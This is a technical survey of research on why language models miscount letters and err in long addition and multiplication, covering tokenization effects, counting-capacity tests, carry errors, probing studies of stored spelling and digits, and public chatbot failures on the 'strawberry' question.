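The models in these two studies received every word as tokens. A correlation between errors and the number of tokens can therefore compare words split in two with words split in three, but it can't compare either with words whose letters the models could see directly.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model miscounts the letters in 30% of two-token words and 30% of three-token words, but would miscount only 5% of either kind if it received single letters. Tokenization then causes 25 of every 30 errors, even though the number of tokens in a word has no correlation with the errors.

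Splitting a word into more tokens can both help and hurt letter counting. If a nine-letter word is split into three tokens rather than kept as one, the model has more letter counts to add but shorter spellings to recall. These effects may cancel out. The results from *CHARBENCH* are compatible with this. For counting a letter, accuracy correlated more strongly with the average number of letters per token (−0.14) than with the number of tokens (−0.05), though longer words also tend to have longer tokens.

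Even a strong correlation wouldn't have shown that tokens cause the errors, because longer words have more letters, more repeated letters and more tokens, and Fu and colleagues' correlations don't separate these. To test this, researchers have to give a model the same word split into tokens in different ways. When Zheng and colleagues did so, Llama was only modestly better at counting letters with single-letter tokens, so its usual tokens caused some of its errors but probably not most.

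The word lists are evidence that models have some information about letters and that each extra token border adds little to the risk of a miscount. They also suggest that something goes wrong in the counting, which needs to be tested with items that are easy to tell apart.

### Counting items that aren't hidden

In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave models a sequence such as "a, a, a, a" and asked how many items it contained. The delimiters separate the items in the text, so the model doesn't need to know how any word is spelled. They tested every length in ascending order and defined a model's counting capacity as the length at which exact answers stop being the majority.

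One study tested counting in 205 models, some both with and without reasoning, for a total of 296 measurements. In every case where a limit could be located, the model eventually lost count. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Accuracy fell abruptly, typically from above 80% to below 20% over a stretch about a tenth as long as the capacity. Newer models also lost count, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reaching 317 items and Claude Sonnet 5 reaching 89. Across release years, median capacity rose by a factor of 1.6, while the amount of text that models accept rose by a factor of about 80.

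Reasoning reliably helped Xu and Ma's models count letters in words, but here the median change in capacity was zero across 77 models tested with reasoning on and off. The median model wrote 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. Dai and Fan suggest that a written note is useful only if the model can connect it to a place in the text. A model that has written "17 so far" can't tell which of several hundred identical a's was the seventeenth. The letters in a word differ, though, and the model can write them out one by one.

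Many of the wrong answers were round numbers, and others were off by a round amount. Of the 47 errors that Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash made past its limit, 32 were exactly 100 too low. One possible cause is a slip in writing a multi-digit number, so Dai and Fan asked for the answer in English words instead. The limits didn't consistently rise or fall, and half of Gemini's errors were still exactly 100 too low. But Gemini reasons before it answers, so it could have made the slip in its reasoning.

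In an earlier version of the work, *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (May 2026), Dai and Fan tested 126 model variants and described the test as free of confusion from tokens. Their later results qualify that claim. One leading model counted to 89 when commas separated the a's, but only to 19 when section signs (§) did. Across 16 models and 11 ways of writing the sequence, differences between models accounted for 77% of the variation in capacity, and the way of writing accounted for 6%. Among six open models with similar capacities, the shares were 39% and 30%. The way the sequence is written therefore affects capacity, but Dai and Fan don't separate the effect of its tokens from that of unfamiliar symbols.

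These results are good evidence that models have a weakness in counting that is separate from any difficulty with spelling. But the weakness appears at counts too large to explain errors on "strawberry", which has ten letters and three r's, since most models can count far more than three separated items. A closer parallel is a sequence in which the items to count are scattered among others, as the r's are among the other letters. When Dai and Fan tested the six open models on such sequences, accuracy without reasoning fell to between 10% and 48%, even for counts that the same models handled easily when all the items were alike. Picking out the right items and counting them in the same step thus seems to be harder than counting alone, whether or not the items are hidden inside tokens.

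### Sums of up to 100 digits

Errors in sums are more informative than wrong letter counts, because each wrong digit has a position and a size. *AI-rithmetic*, a paper that six Google researchers published in February 2026, classifies thousands of these errors in addition. The prompt was "What is A + B? Write just the answer." For every length from 1 to 100 digits, the researchers generated 100 pairs of random numbers of that length, so each model got 10,000 sums. They ignored commas and any surrounding words when marking the answers.

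All the models became much less accurate as the numbers grew, except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. Most made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. The researchers tried several other prompts, but none raised accuracy significantly. They then checked the wrong answers for two patterns.

In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted. The correct answer to 555555 + 123456 is 679011. If the first number moves one place to the left, the sum becomes 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006, so an answer that begins with 567900 counts as a misalignment error. The test allows shifts of up to ten places in either direction and requires the first six digits to match. A random answer would meet this standard about 0.002% of the time.

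A **close-carry error** occurs when the model carries from a column that adds up to 9, making the digit to its left one too high, or fails to carry from a column that adds up to 10, making that digit one too low. To identify these errors, the researchers find the first wrong digit from the left and add up the column to its right, including any carry into that column. For 10 + 19 = 29, an answer in the thirties is a close-carry error, and so is an answer in the twenties for 11 + 19 = 30.

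| Model | Digits per token | Errors that fit either pattern | Most common shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | up to 3 (inferred) | 87.9% | 3 places |
| GPT-4o | up to 3 | 77.5% | 3 places |
| GPT-5 | up to 3 | 62.9% | not given |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 (inferred) | 92.4% | 1 place |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 (inferred) | 60.4% | 1 place |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 55.6% | 1 place |

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were misalignments. Across all the models, 8,081 wrong answers matched only the misalignment pattern, 9,347 matched only the close-carry pattern, and 543 matched both. Some of the unexplained errors were answers that ran on far too long, occasionally for thousands of digits. Others may be misalignments that began partway through an answer, which the test misses because it compares only the first digits.

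Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution usually wrote a short Python program and was much more accurate than the rest. It still made some errors, either because it didn't use the tool or because it copied the result incorrectly.

The researchers don't report whether the other models reasoned before answering, although several of them can. This could change the results considerably, since GPT-5 made far fewer mistakes on Kreitner and colleagues' addition problems when it reasoned at length. The companies have since released newer models, such as the Claude and Gemini models that Dai and Fan tested on counting, so the figures are for an earlier generation.

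### Shifts of one token

The most common shift was three places for GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which use three-digit tokens, and one place for the three models that use single-digit tokens. Both shifts are one token long. Nothing about arithmetic makes a shift of three places more likely than one or two, so this is strong evidence that tokens determine the form of the error.

As the numbers got longer, the misalignment rates also rose and fell in a three-digit cycle in GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, but not in the models that tokenize each digit separately. GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when the number of digits was divisible by three. For instance, a 75-digit number splits evenly into three-digit tokens, while a 76-digit number has a single digit in its last token.

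This pattern confirms that tokenization matters, but the simplest argument from alignment doesn't predict it. Both numbers in each sum had the same length, so their tokens always lined up. The answer's tokens are out of line with theirs only when the answer is one digit longer, as in the sums that GPT-3.5 got wrong without commas. That happens in about 60% of random sums of this kind, at every length, so it gives no advantage to lengths that are multiples of three.

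A better explanation may be that grouping from the left and grouping from the right coincide when a number's length is a multiple of three. Each input token then covers the same digit places as a comma-separated group. At other lengths, the number ends in a shorter token, and every token before it covers unusual places. The researchers also point to these short tokens. They don't give separate results for sums whose answer is a digit longer than the numbers being added, which would show whether GPT-5 shares GPT-3.5's difficulty with such sums.

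Models that give every digit its own token made more misalignment errors than models with longer tokens, so mixed token lengths can't be the whole problem. The researchers suggest that longer tokens may help overall, with part of the benefit lost when the last token is short. This makes sense if the difficulty is finding the matching place in two long sequences, because a 75-digit number takes 75 single-digit tokens but only 25 three-digit tokens. But all three single-digit models come from Google and none of the others do, so the cause could also be some other difference in how the companies train their models.

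### Carries near the threshold

Close-carry errors don't require any particular grouping of digits. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied them in Qwen3-4B, a small open model that uses single-digit tokens, with 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. Their explanation starts from a quantity they call the carry potential. For any digit of the answer, it is the total of the columns to the right, written as a decimal:

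Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The correct carry is Φ rounded down. For the hundreds digit of 256 + 142, the tens add to 9 and the units to 8, so Φ = 0.9 + 0.08 = 0.98 and the carry is 0. For 147 + 255, the tens also add to 9 but the units add to 12, so Φ = 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02 and the carry is 1.

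Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates the potential Φ with random noise and then rounds down. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the chance of an error depends on how close Φ is to a whole number. They fitted σ to the model's errors and got about 0.05. With that much noise, a potential of 0.98 or 1.02 gives the wrong carry about 34% of the time, a potential of 0.90 about 2% of the time, and a potential of 0.50 practically never. The measured rate of off-by-one errors followed this pattern, peaking near whole numbers and falling almost to zero halfway between them. The fitted curve accounted for about 80% of the variation.

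For sums of two numbers, the close carries in *AI-rithmetic* are exactly the cases where the potential Φ is within a tenth of 1. Φ is between 0.9 and 1 for a column that totals 9, and between 1 and 1.1 for one that totals 10. The two papers therefore describe the same kind of error in different models with different tokens.

They also suggest a way to separate the noise explanation from the one-column lookahead of Baeumel and colleagues. If the digits of the next column add up to 8 and it receives a carry, the total is 9. A model that uses only that column's digits should make no mistake here, because 8 can't produce a carry. A model with a noisy estimate of Φ should sometimes go wrong. With random digits, nearly half of all close carries are either this case or its counterpart, where the digits add up to 10 and no carry arrives. Sorting the errors already collected for *AI-rithmetic* into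 these groups would test the two explanations against each other.

### Errors that strike independently

The Google researchers also asked whether one close-carry error makes another more likely. In the simplest alternative, the model gets every other digit right and fails at each close carry with the same probability p, regardless of what happened before. A sum with n close carries is then correct with probability

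P(correct) = (1 − p)ⁿ

About a fifth of columns are close carries, so a sum of two 75-digit numbers has about 15 of them. If a model gets 5% of close carries wrong, its chance of getting the whole sum right is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%.

This is LeCun's formula for compounding errors, applied only to the difficult steps instead of every token. The test used sums with exactly 15 close carries and excluded answers with other kinds of error. Because p was chosen for each model to match its overall error rate, that match is not evidence for the formula. The test was whether the formula also predicted where the first error would fall. If p is 5%, the first error should come at the first close carry in 5% of sums, at the second in 4.75%, and so on, with each figure 95% of the one before.

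The predicted positions were often near the actual ones, particularly for Gemma 3 27B, so independence is a good first approximation for this one kind of error. However, several models made fewer errors than predicted at the last close carry, near the right-hand end of the number, where accuracy was generally higher.

### How accuracy falls with length

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that a constant chance of error per output token is a poor fit for results on whole answers. They used about 200,000 prompts to test Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight repetitive tasks, including addition, multiplication and reversing a list. All three models reasoned before answering.

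They propose that small inaccuracies in attention build up over the length of the input. The network attends slightly to digits it should ignore, and the resulting errors add up until they exceed a threshold and the model picks a wrong token. The formula has two adjustable numbers. One, r, measures the noise. The other, q, is the number of independent directions in which the network's output can go wrong. For q = 2, the formula simplifies to

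P(correct) = 1 − e^(−1/(r·c²))

where c is the length of the task. In the example below, r is 0.0004, and the chance of error per step in the other column is set so that the two formulas agree at length 50:

| Length | Constant chance of error per step | Raju and Netrapalli's formula, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 79.5% | 98.2% |
| 50 | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| 100 | 40.0% | 22.1% |

In Raju and Netrapalli's formula, accuracy stays near 100% for short tasks and then drops quickly, whereas a constant chance of error at each step would make it fall from the start. The formula fit most of their results well but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy changed erratically with length. They suspected that the model uses different methods for different lengths. When they made it split the numbers into lists of digits and follow a fixed procedure, its accuracy fit the formula.

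A good fit is only modest evidence for the proposed mechanism, because a formula with two adjustable numbers can match many falling curves. Raju and Netrapalli acknowledge that a version in which the errors build up more slowly fits about as well. They chose their version partly because its values of q were easier to interpret.

A change they made to the prompt gives stronger evidence. If the difficulty is attending to the right digit, labeling each digit should help. They told Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite numbers as polynomials, so that 347 becomes 3x² + 4x + 7, and to multiply those. Its accuracy rose above that of the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt. Nogueira and colleagues saw a similar benefit in 2021 when they marked the place of each digit for T5. Such labels may also help by making the model follow a more careful procedure.

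The two groups' results conflict less than their formulas appear to. *AI-rithmetic* tests independence only for close carries, in sums with a fixed number of them, after removing misalignments. Raju and Netrapalli measure whole answers, with every kind of error included, from models that first used a chain of thought. A model could make independent carry errors and still lose track of which digit it is on more often as the numbers get longer.

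### Multiplication

The noisy-carry explanation has so far not extended to multiplication. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, October 2026) tested five small open models on 16,991 multiplications, from one digit by one digit up to three digits by four. The prompt was just the problem and an equals sign, and the models could write at most ten tokens, which left no room for reasoning.

For products of two-digit numbers, Qwen3.5-2B's errors didn't cluster around whole-number values of the carry potential, and the best version of Wen and colleagues' curve fitted worse than a flat line. Carries do make multiplication harder, since accuracy was higher on problems without any, but the potentials are larger and more varied than in addition. The potential stays below 3 in a sum of three numbers but reaches 17 in 99 × 99, because each column in a multiplication adds up several products.

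Bolton and colleagues instead found that when Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit nearly always had the same parity (odd or even) as the right one. For 47 × 36 = 1692, such an error would give 1672 rather than 1682. A random wrong digit would match the right one's parity 44% of the time, because four of the nine other digits share it.

| Model | Digits per token | Correct products | Wrong tens digits that were odd or even like the right one |
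|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1 | 56.4% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 1 | 60.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1 | 50.4% | 67.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | up to 3 | 25.0% | 45.2% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 1 | 28.8% | 44.0% |

In the highest columns of the longest products, Qwen3.5-2B's errors looked more like those in addition, with 64% and 85% of wrong digits off by one, though there were few errors.

Neither the tokens nor the training objective predicts that a model should identify whether a digit is odd or even more reliably than it identifies the digit itself. Tokens don't explain the differences between models either. Gemma uses single-digit tokens, as the Qwen models do, but doesn't show the pattern. Llama didn't show it even when spaces were added between the digits so that it received them one at a time. Bolton and colleagues caution that Llama and Gemma may have given too many near-random answers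 for a weak pattern to show. But accuracy can't be the only factor, because the smaller Qwen3.5 model got more products right than the larger one and showed the pattern less strongly.

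## What the networks store about letters and digits

A language model receives token numbers rather than letters, which is the popular explanation for the "strawberry" error. But the network may still have learned to spell its tokens, and researchers have looked for this knowledge among its internal values. This research requires open models, and most of those studied have fewer than 15 billion parameters. The models answered without a chain of thought or code execution.

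### How a probe works

To build a probe for the letter r, researchers take several thousand tokens and record the network's values for each one, either its embedding or its activations from a later layer. They label each token by whether it contains an r, then train a small classifier to predict the labels from those values, leaving the network unchanged. If the classifier does well on new tokens, the values hold information about which tokens contain an r.

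A probe can also succeed by a shortcut. A probe that has learned to spell "dog" will easily spell "dogs". Researchers therefore keep words related to the test words out of the training set. They also run the same probe on random values, which contain no spelling information, for comparison.

Even when a probe succeeds without shortcuts, it shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. Suppose the embedding of "berry" records two r's, but no later layer reads that part of the embedding. A probe would find the right count, but the model would still get it wrong. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers have to change the internal values and see whether the output changes. They can delete the information or copy values from one run of the network into another, which is called activation patching. A probe can also miss information that is there,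 as in the earlier work on sums and reversed facts.

### Spelling in the embeddings

In *Models In a Spelling Bee*, Itzhak and Levy (2021) built a probe that receives only a token's embedding and writes out its letters one by one. They trained it on 32,000 tokens and tested it on 1,000 others. It spelled 32.9% of the test tokens exactly right for GPT2-Medium and 31.8% for RoBERTa-Large, a masked model. It spelled none correctly from random embeddings. When the researchers removed close relatives of the test words from the training set, the scores fell to 16.5% and 17.7%.

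These scores are low because the embeddings hold only part of the spelling. A weak probe is not the cause, since the same kind of probe got 93.5% of new tokens right when Itzhak and Levy trained a set of embeddings specifically to store spelling.

In *What do tokens know about their characters*, Kaushal and Mahowald (2022) asked an easier question, whether a token contains a given letter. Half the test tokens contained the letter, so guessing would score about 50 out of 100. The probe scored 93.7 on embeddings from GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, 84.3 on embeddings from GPT-2, and 48.4 on random embeddings.

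The two results are compatible. If a probe is right 94% of the time about each of 26 letters, and its errors are independent, it gets all 26 right for only about one token in five. Even a perfect score wouldn't be enough for counting, because the answer for r is "yes" for both "raw", which has one r, and "berry", which has two.

### How spelling gets into the embeddings

Kaushal and Mahowald tested several explanations of how GPT-J could have learned this. Alphabetical word lists might teach a model first letters, but the probe detected second letters almost as well (94.5% against 95.2%). If models learned mainly from common words that people sometimes spell out, frequent tokens should have been easier, but they weren't.

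Grammar explains a little of the information about letters in a model's embeddings. About 12% of English words contain a y, but 85% of adverbs do, so a word's part of speech helps predict whether it contains a y. A probe that received only grammatical information scored 61.2 at best, compared with 93.7 for a probe that received full embeddings.

The other explanation is that tokenizers represent the same word in many different ways. GPT-J's tokenizer keeps "dictionary" whole after a space but otherwise splits it into d|ictionary, and it splits "dictionaries" into d|iction|aries. A model that has learned which letters each token contains can relate these pieces to one another. Kaushal and Mahowald estimated that a long word, with its variants and misspellings, is split in more than 200 different ways in a large sample of text.

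To test this, they trained simple word embeddings on text with some words split at random. Splitting 5% of the words raised the probe's score from 63.2 to 66.0, while splitting half lowered it to 62.3. The effect is small, but Sims and colleagues later found a much larger one when they trained language models on random splits.

If embeddings contain only part of the spelling, supplying the rest might improve a model. Itzhak and Levy gave RoBERTa-Large embeddings that already stored each token's spelling, then trained it as usual. After 1,000 steps, its loss stayed within 0.01 of the loss of a model that started with random embeddings. Rabe and colleagues did find an improvement, but it was only 0.015, so the two results are close. Itzhak and Levy supplied the spelling only at the start, where later training could overwrite it, while Rabe and colleagues kept it in the input throughout.

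### Where the network works out a spelling

In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) tested spelling in four models of about seven to eight billion parameters. They gave each model three worked examples and asked it to spell out single-token words of five or more letters, such as "l i b e r t" for the token "libert". Llama-3-8B spelled 94.4% of its tokens perfectly, and Amber, the weakest model, spelled 58.9% perfectly.

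Hiraoka and Inui then trained probes to predict the letter at each position from the models' embeddings. For every model but Amber, the probes predicted more than 80% of first letters correctly, but their accuracy fell steadily for later letters. The models themselves wrote the later letters much more accurately than the probes predicted them. Hiraoka and Inui conclude that the embeddings don't fully encode spelling and that later layers reconstruct it.

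They probed every layer just before the model wrote each letter. The probes' accuracy was moderate in the early layers, fell, and then rose sharply at what they call the breakthrough. In Llama-3-8B, the breakthrough came a little before the middle of the network. In three of the four models, the breakthrough layer was also the layer that attended most to the word being spelled, as one would expect if the network retrieves the letters from that word.

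Probes of late layers are less informative than their high accuracy suggests. In the last layers the model is about to write the letter, so decoding it there shows little more than that the model can spell. Information about the letter may already have been in the embedding, in a form that the first probe couldn't decode.

The contrast between tasks is more useful. In Xu and Ma's test, Llama 3 counted a letter correctly in only about a third of the words, though the words and prompts differed between tasks. Hiraoka and Inui regard spelling out a word as a separately learned skill that doesn't carry over to tasks such as inserting a letter or spelling backwards.

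### From single letters back to words

Researchers have also tested the opposite case, in which the model receives single letters and has to recognize the words. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, gave three models general-knowledge and science questions with every character as a separate token. At each layer, they compared the activations with the embeddings of all tokens in the vocabulary and listed the five best matches at each position. If one of a question's normal tokens appeared in these lists, they counted it as recovered. These are the results for one set of easy science questions:

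| Model | Accuracy, normal tokens | Accuracy, single characters | Normal tokens recovered, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8% | 93.3% | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | 93.3% | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.6% | 52.8% | 69.9% |

Qwen kept almost all its accuracy with the lowest recovery score, so the score is a poor guide for comparing different families of models.

Yang and colleagues then tested whether the models use the recovered words. They removed the part of the activations that pointed towards each word's normal token, in every layer from a chosen one to the last. Accuracy fell substantially when the removal began in the early layers and hardly at all when it began late. Starting early also alters more layers, which may account for some of the difference. But blocking attention between the letters of the same word gave a consistent result. Blocking it in the first five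 layers made the models recover fewer words, and blocking it from the early layers onward lowered their accuracy.

This may help explain why single-letter tokens improved letter counting so little in some earlier experiments. If the network quickly turns letters back into words and then works with the words, the letters are available only briefly. But Yang and colleagues didn't test letter tasks.

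### Digits inside a number

Number tokens hide digits as word tokens hide letters. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found that the network recovers them. They studied Llama-3-8B, with its tokens of up to three digits, and Mistral-7B, with its single-digit ones. Their probes place each digit *t* on a circle, at the point

(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

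so that 9 lies next to 0. On new numbers below about 2,000, the probes got every digit right 91% of the time for Llama and 92% for Mistral. A probe for the whole number at once succeeded less than 1% of the time.

Llama's mistakes are consistent with this. When adding 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which equals 833, it is more likely to answer 823 or 633 than 834. Across sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers had just one wrong digit. Levy and Geva suggest that the model misreads a digit, but a missed carry would also turn 833 into 823.

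Levy and Geva also tested whether Llama uses these circles. While the model worked on a problem such as "375 + 0 =", they moved its representation of one digit to the opposite side of the circle, which should change the 7 to a 2 and the answer to 325. The model gave exactly the intended answer 10% to 15% of the time, depending on the digit, compared with 0.1% for a random replacement. About half the answers were at least close. The model therefore uses the circles to some extent, but editing them controlled the answer only loosely, even though a probe can read them 91% of the time. Levy and Geva allow that the model may also store the same number in other ways.

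### Rules or rotations

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) traced arithmetic to a small share of the network's neurons, about 200 in each of the later layers of Llama-3-8B. Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. If a second neuron raised the scores of numbers between 120 and 165, and a third raised the scores of numbers ending in 8 (both invented examples), only 158, the correct answer, would be raised by all three.

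The researchers could assign 91% of the important neurons to patterns of this kind. Switching off the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on problems that fit it by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, and had less effect on other problems. They call the model's method a "bag of heuristics", as distinct from a general procedure or a memorized table of sums. When the model failed, it still had relevant neurons, but they gave the right answer slightly less support.

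Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a more orderly method, in which the network represents a number by its size and by its position on four circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. To add two numbers, it adds their angles, like moving the hand of a clock. For 47 + 38, the position on the circle of 100 moves 0.47 of a turn and then another 0.38, ending at 0.85, which stands for 85. On the circle of 10, the final digits 7 and 8 give 0.7 + 0.8 = 1.5 turns, which stands for a final digit of 5. The numbers 85 and 185 have the same position on all four circles, so only their size distinguishes them.

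They replaced GPT-J's activations for one of the numbers with a reconstruction from this formula, which has only nine terms. The reconstruction raised the right answer's score by 7.2, while the real activations raised it by 8.3. They didn't find out how the network combines the two angles, which is the central step of the method.

| Study | Models | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Levy and Geva | Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B | Up to about 2,000 |
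| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama-3-8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | Single tokens, up to 1,000 for Llama-3-8B |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-3.1-8B | 0 to 99 |

The three accounts differ less about what the networks contain than about how to describe it. A neuron that promotes results ending in 8 can be described as following a rule or as responding periodically, once every ten numbers. Levy and Geva's circle for the units digit is the same as Kantamneni and Tegmark's circle of 10. The accounts mainly disagree about whether the pieces form one algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues consider periodic features only part of a larger mechanism, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the method they identified may be one of several that a network uses together. They also found weaker evidence for it in Llama than in the other two models.

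None of this work explains the errors in long sums. In the two studies of addition, every number fits into one token, so the network never has to line up tokens or carry between them. Both studies warn that models with single-digit tokens may work differently.

### Stored letters and wrong counts

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, claim to have found the point where letter counting fails. They tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with two to nine billion parameters on 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so chance accuracy was 33%. The models did little better than that, and Gemma and Qwen nearly always answered 1.

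Datta and colleagues report that the early and middle layers contain information about the letters, and a few components in the last layers lower the score of the correct count. They think models often compute the right answer and then suppress it. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) attributes a similar counting failure to how information moves through the network.

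There are reasons to doubt these findings. Datta and colleagues tested the probe on words it wasn't trained on, but long words tend to contain more of any letter, so the probe could predict counts partly from length. For activation patching, they selected prompts on which the model already leaned towards the right count, so those experiments are weak evidence about the cases where it fails. Some of the suppression may also be a general push towards 1, the most common answer, which would count as suppression whenever the right answer is 2 or 3.

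In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) separated what a network stores about a word from what it works out when asked. They probed 16 open models (0.6 to 14 billion parameters) at the word itself in a neutral sentence ('The word "cat" appears in this sentence.') and at the end of a question about the word, where the answer should come. They measured how much better each probe did than a guess based on simple facts such as the word's length and which letters it contains.

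In all 16 models, the word's own tokens carried information about its first, last and most frequent letters. For the last letter, 73% of this was already in the embedding. The amount at the word's tokens didn't grow reliably with model size, but the amount at the end of the question did, though only in the later layers. For the last letter, the smallest Qwen3 model beat the guess by 31 points at the word and 26 at the end of the question, while Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, beat it by 34 and 43. Larger models thus seem to make more use of a similar amount of stored information, though Acharya and colleagues make no claim about what the networks use, because they only read the activations and didn't change them.

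Word length, by contrast, could hardly be predicted better from the word's own tokens than by the simple guess, but it became readable once the model was asked for it. Counts were even harder to find. Acharya and colleagues could measure them only after choosing words for which the shortcuts didn't work. For the number of distinct letters, the stored information then added only 8 to 10 points.

The input hides the letters, but training restores part of the spelling, so it is too strong to say that models can't see letters. When a model gets the last letter of a word wrong, it may well have stored that letter and failed to use it. A letter count probably has to be worked out from the partly stored spelling, so it is also too strong to say that models store the count and fail to output it. This also helps explain why writing the word out first often works, since spelling is the letter task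 that these models have learned best.

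## How the failures fared in released systems, 2023 to 2026

A failure can disappear from a commercial product while the underlying difficulty remains. A company can change the cause, for example by replacing the tokenizer. It can train the model on a well-known example, which may fix that example and little else. It can also work around the problem by having the model reason at length or run a program. The failure persists on questions that none of these remedies reaches.

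Companies have mostly not addressed the cause of the letter failure, which is subword tokenization. Minixhofer and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that all leading language models still used it. Companies have made more changes to how digits are tokenized. Trinity Large, for instance, groups digits from the right, though this doesn't remove the difficulty with carries.

### What a single chat can show

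Most of the evidence about how released products handle letters comes from chats that users posted online. People share failures more readily than successes, chatbots choose their words partly at random, and a company can change the model behind a product without announcing it.

*AI systems still can't count* (2025), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, shows how much results can vary. The task was to write a short paragraph in which the second letters of the sentences spell "CODE". DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o and Gemini used the first letters instead. The reasoning model o1 made the same mistake in a test by the news site Ars Technica, but came close to a correct answer when the blogger tried it. A more expensive version, o1 pro, succeeded after four minutes and ten seconds.

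The wording of a question also affects the answer. By 5 December 2024, GPT-4o correctly answered "How many instances of the letter R are there in the word 'strawberry'?", according to Language Log's *The "Letter Equity Task Force"* (2024). A reader who typed "How many Rs are in strawberry?" still got the answer two.

In a longer test described in the same post, the blogger asked GPT-4o how many e's are in the first sentence of the US Declaration of Independence. GPT-4o listed the words with a count for each, but left out some words and miscounted others. It reported a total of 56, although its own counts added up to 55 and the right answer is 50. When the blogger asked again, GPT-4o answered 50 and supplied a short program that worked. Tokenization hides individual letters from the model, which may explain the wrong counts for single words but not the missing words or the addition error.

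xAI's chatbot Grok did worse on the same sentence. *Grok (mis-)counting letters again* (Language Log, 2024) reports that it counted 4 h's and then 17, when there are 27. It also miscounted the occurrences of "the" and "of". Tokens don't hide short, common words like these, so part of Grok's trouble must have been with counting or keeping its place in the sentence.

### "Strawberry" and "cranberry"

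The "strawberry" question went viral in August 2024. Language Log's *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* (2024) quotes the novelist John Scalzi, who found that a chatbot would give the right number after some persuasion but return to the wrong one later in the same conversation.

By that December, the blogger found that GPT-4o could now count various letters in single words, beyond the famous example. But another reader reported the same day that ChatGPT found two r's in "cranberry", which has three, and seven in a random string that has six.

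In November 2025, Rabe and colleagues found that the most advanced models answered the plain "strawberry" question correctly but still failed on slight variations. Their screenshots show mistakes by ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini. Gemini failed when they added an extra r to "strawberry" and a distracting parenthesis to the question. Other failures involved misspelled or made-up words. They say such examples were easy to find, but they selected them from several attempts, so the screenshots don't show how often the models fail. In January 2026 they collected more chats as evidence that companies had explicitly trained recent models on the "strawberry" question.

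In contrast to some other reports from that winter, *GPT-5.2 still counts two r's in strawberry* (Gülen, 2025) reported in December that OpenAI's new model answered two when asked how many r's are in "strawberry", while Claude, Gemini, Grok, Qwen, Perplexity and Copilot all answered three. It is unclear from the article whether GPT-5.2 reasoned before answering.

On 28 April 2026, the official ChatGPT account on X announced that ChatGPT could "at long last" count the r's in "strawberry". TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple how many rs* (2026) reports that users soon found it miscounting the r's in "cranberry", and one posted a reply in which it counted only one. According to the article's Spanish edition, *ChatGPT anunció que por fin puede superar la sencilla prueba*, the reporter then tried GPT-5.5, which got "strawberry" right but counted two r's in "cranberry".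 The technology site 9to5Google also reports that ChatGPT repeatedly found one r in "cranberry".

Both sites suspected that OpenAI had fixed the specific question. It could have used a rule in the software around the model or examples in the training data. The model could also have learned the answer from the web, where articles about the failure have stated for two years that "strawberry" has three r's. Users can't tell from a chat which of these happened, and in every case the model may be recalling the answer without counting. A correct answer about "strawberry" is therefore now nearly worthless as a test of letter counting.

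### Why the answer was so often "two"

According to Gülen, the tokenizer splits "strawberry" into st, raw and berry, and the model counts the tokens containing an r instead of the r's. If so, a model should find only one r in "berry", which is a single token. ChatGPT correctly answered two for "berry" in the December 2024 chats, though these used an earlier model than GPT-5.2.

Token boundaries also vary with how a word is written. Rabe and colleagues show that GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "stra" and "wberry" when it follows a space. They list 16 ways of writing the word, with different capitals and punctuation, that together use 22 different tokens. A model that has learned the right answer for one of these token sequences may not have learned it for the rest.

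A commenter on Language Log suggested that the answer "two" comes from human conversation, where someone who asks how many r's are in "strawberry" probably wants to know whether "berry" has one r or two, and a helpful person says two. This fits the answer of two for "cranberry", but not the answer of one that ChatGPT gave in 2026. Fu and colleagues found that eight models tended to undercount letters that occur more than once, which fits both answers.

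### Errors on less famous words

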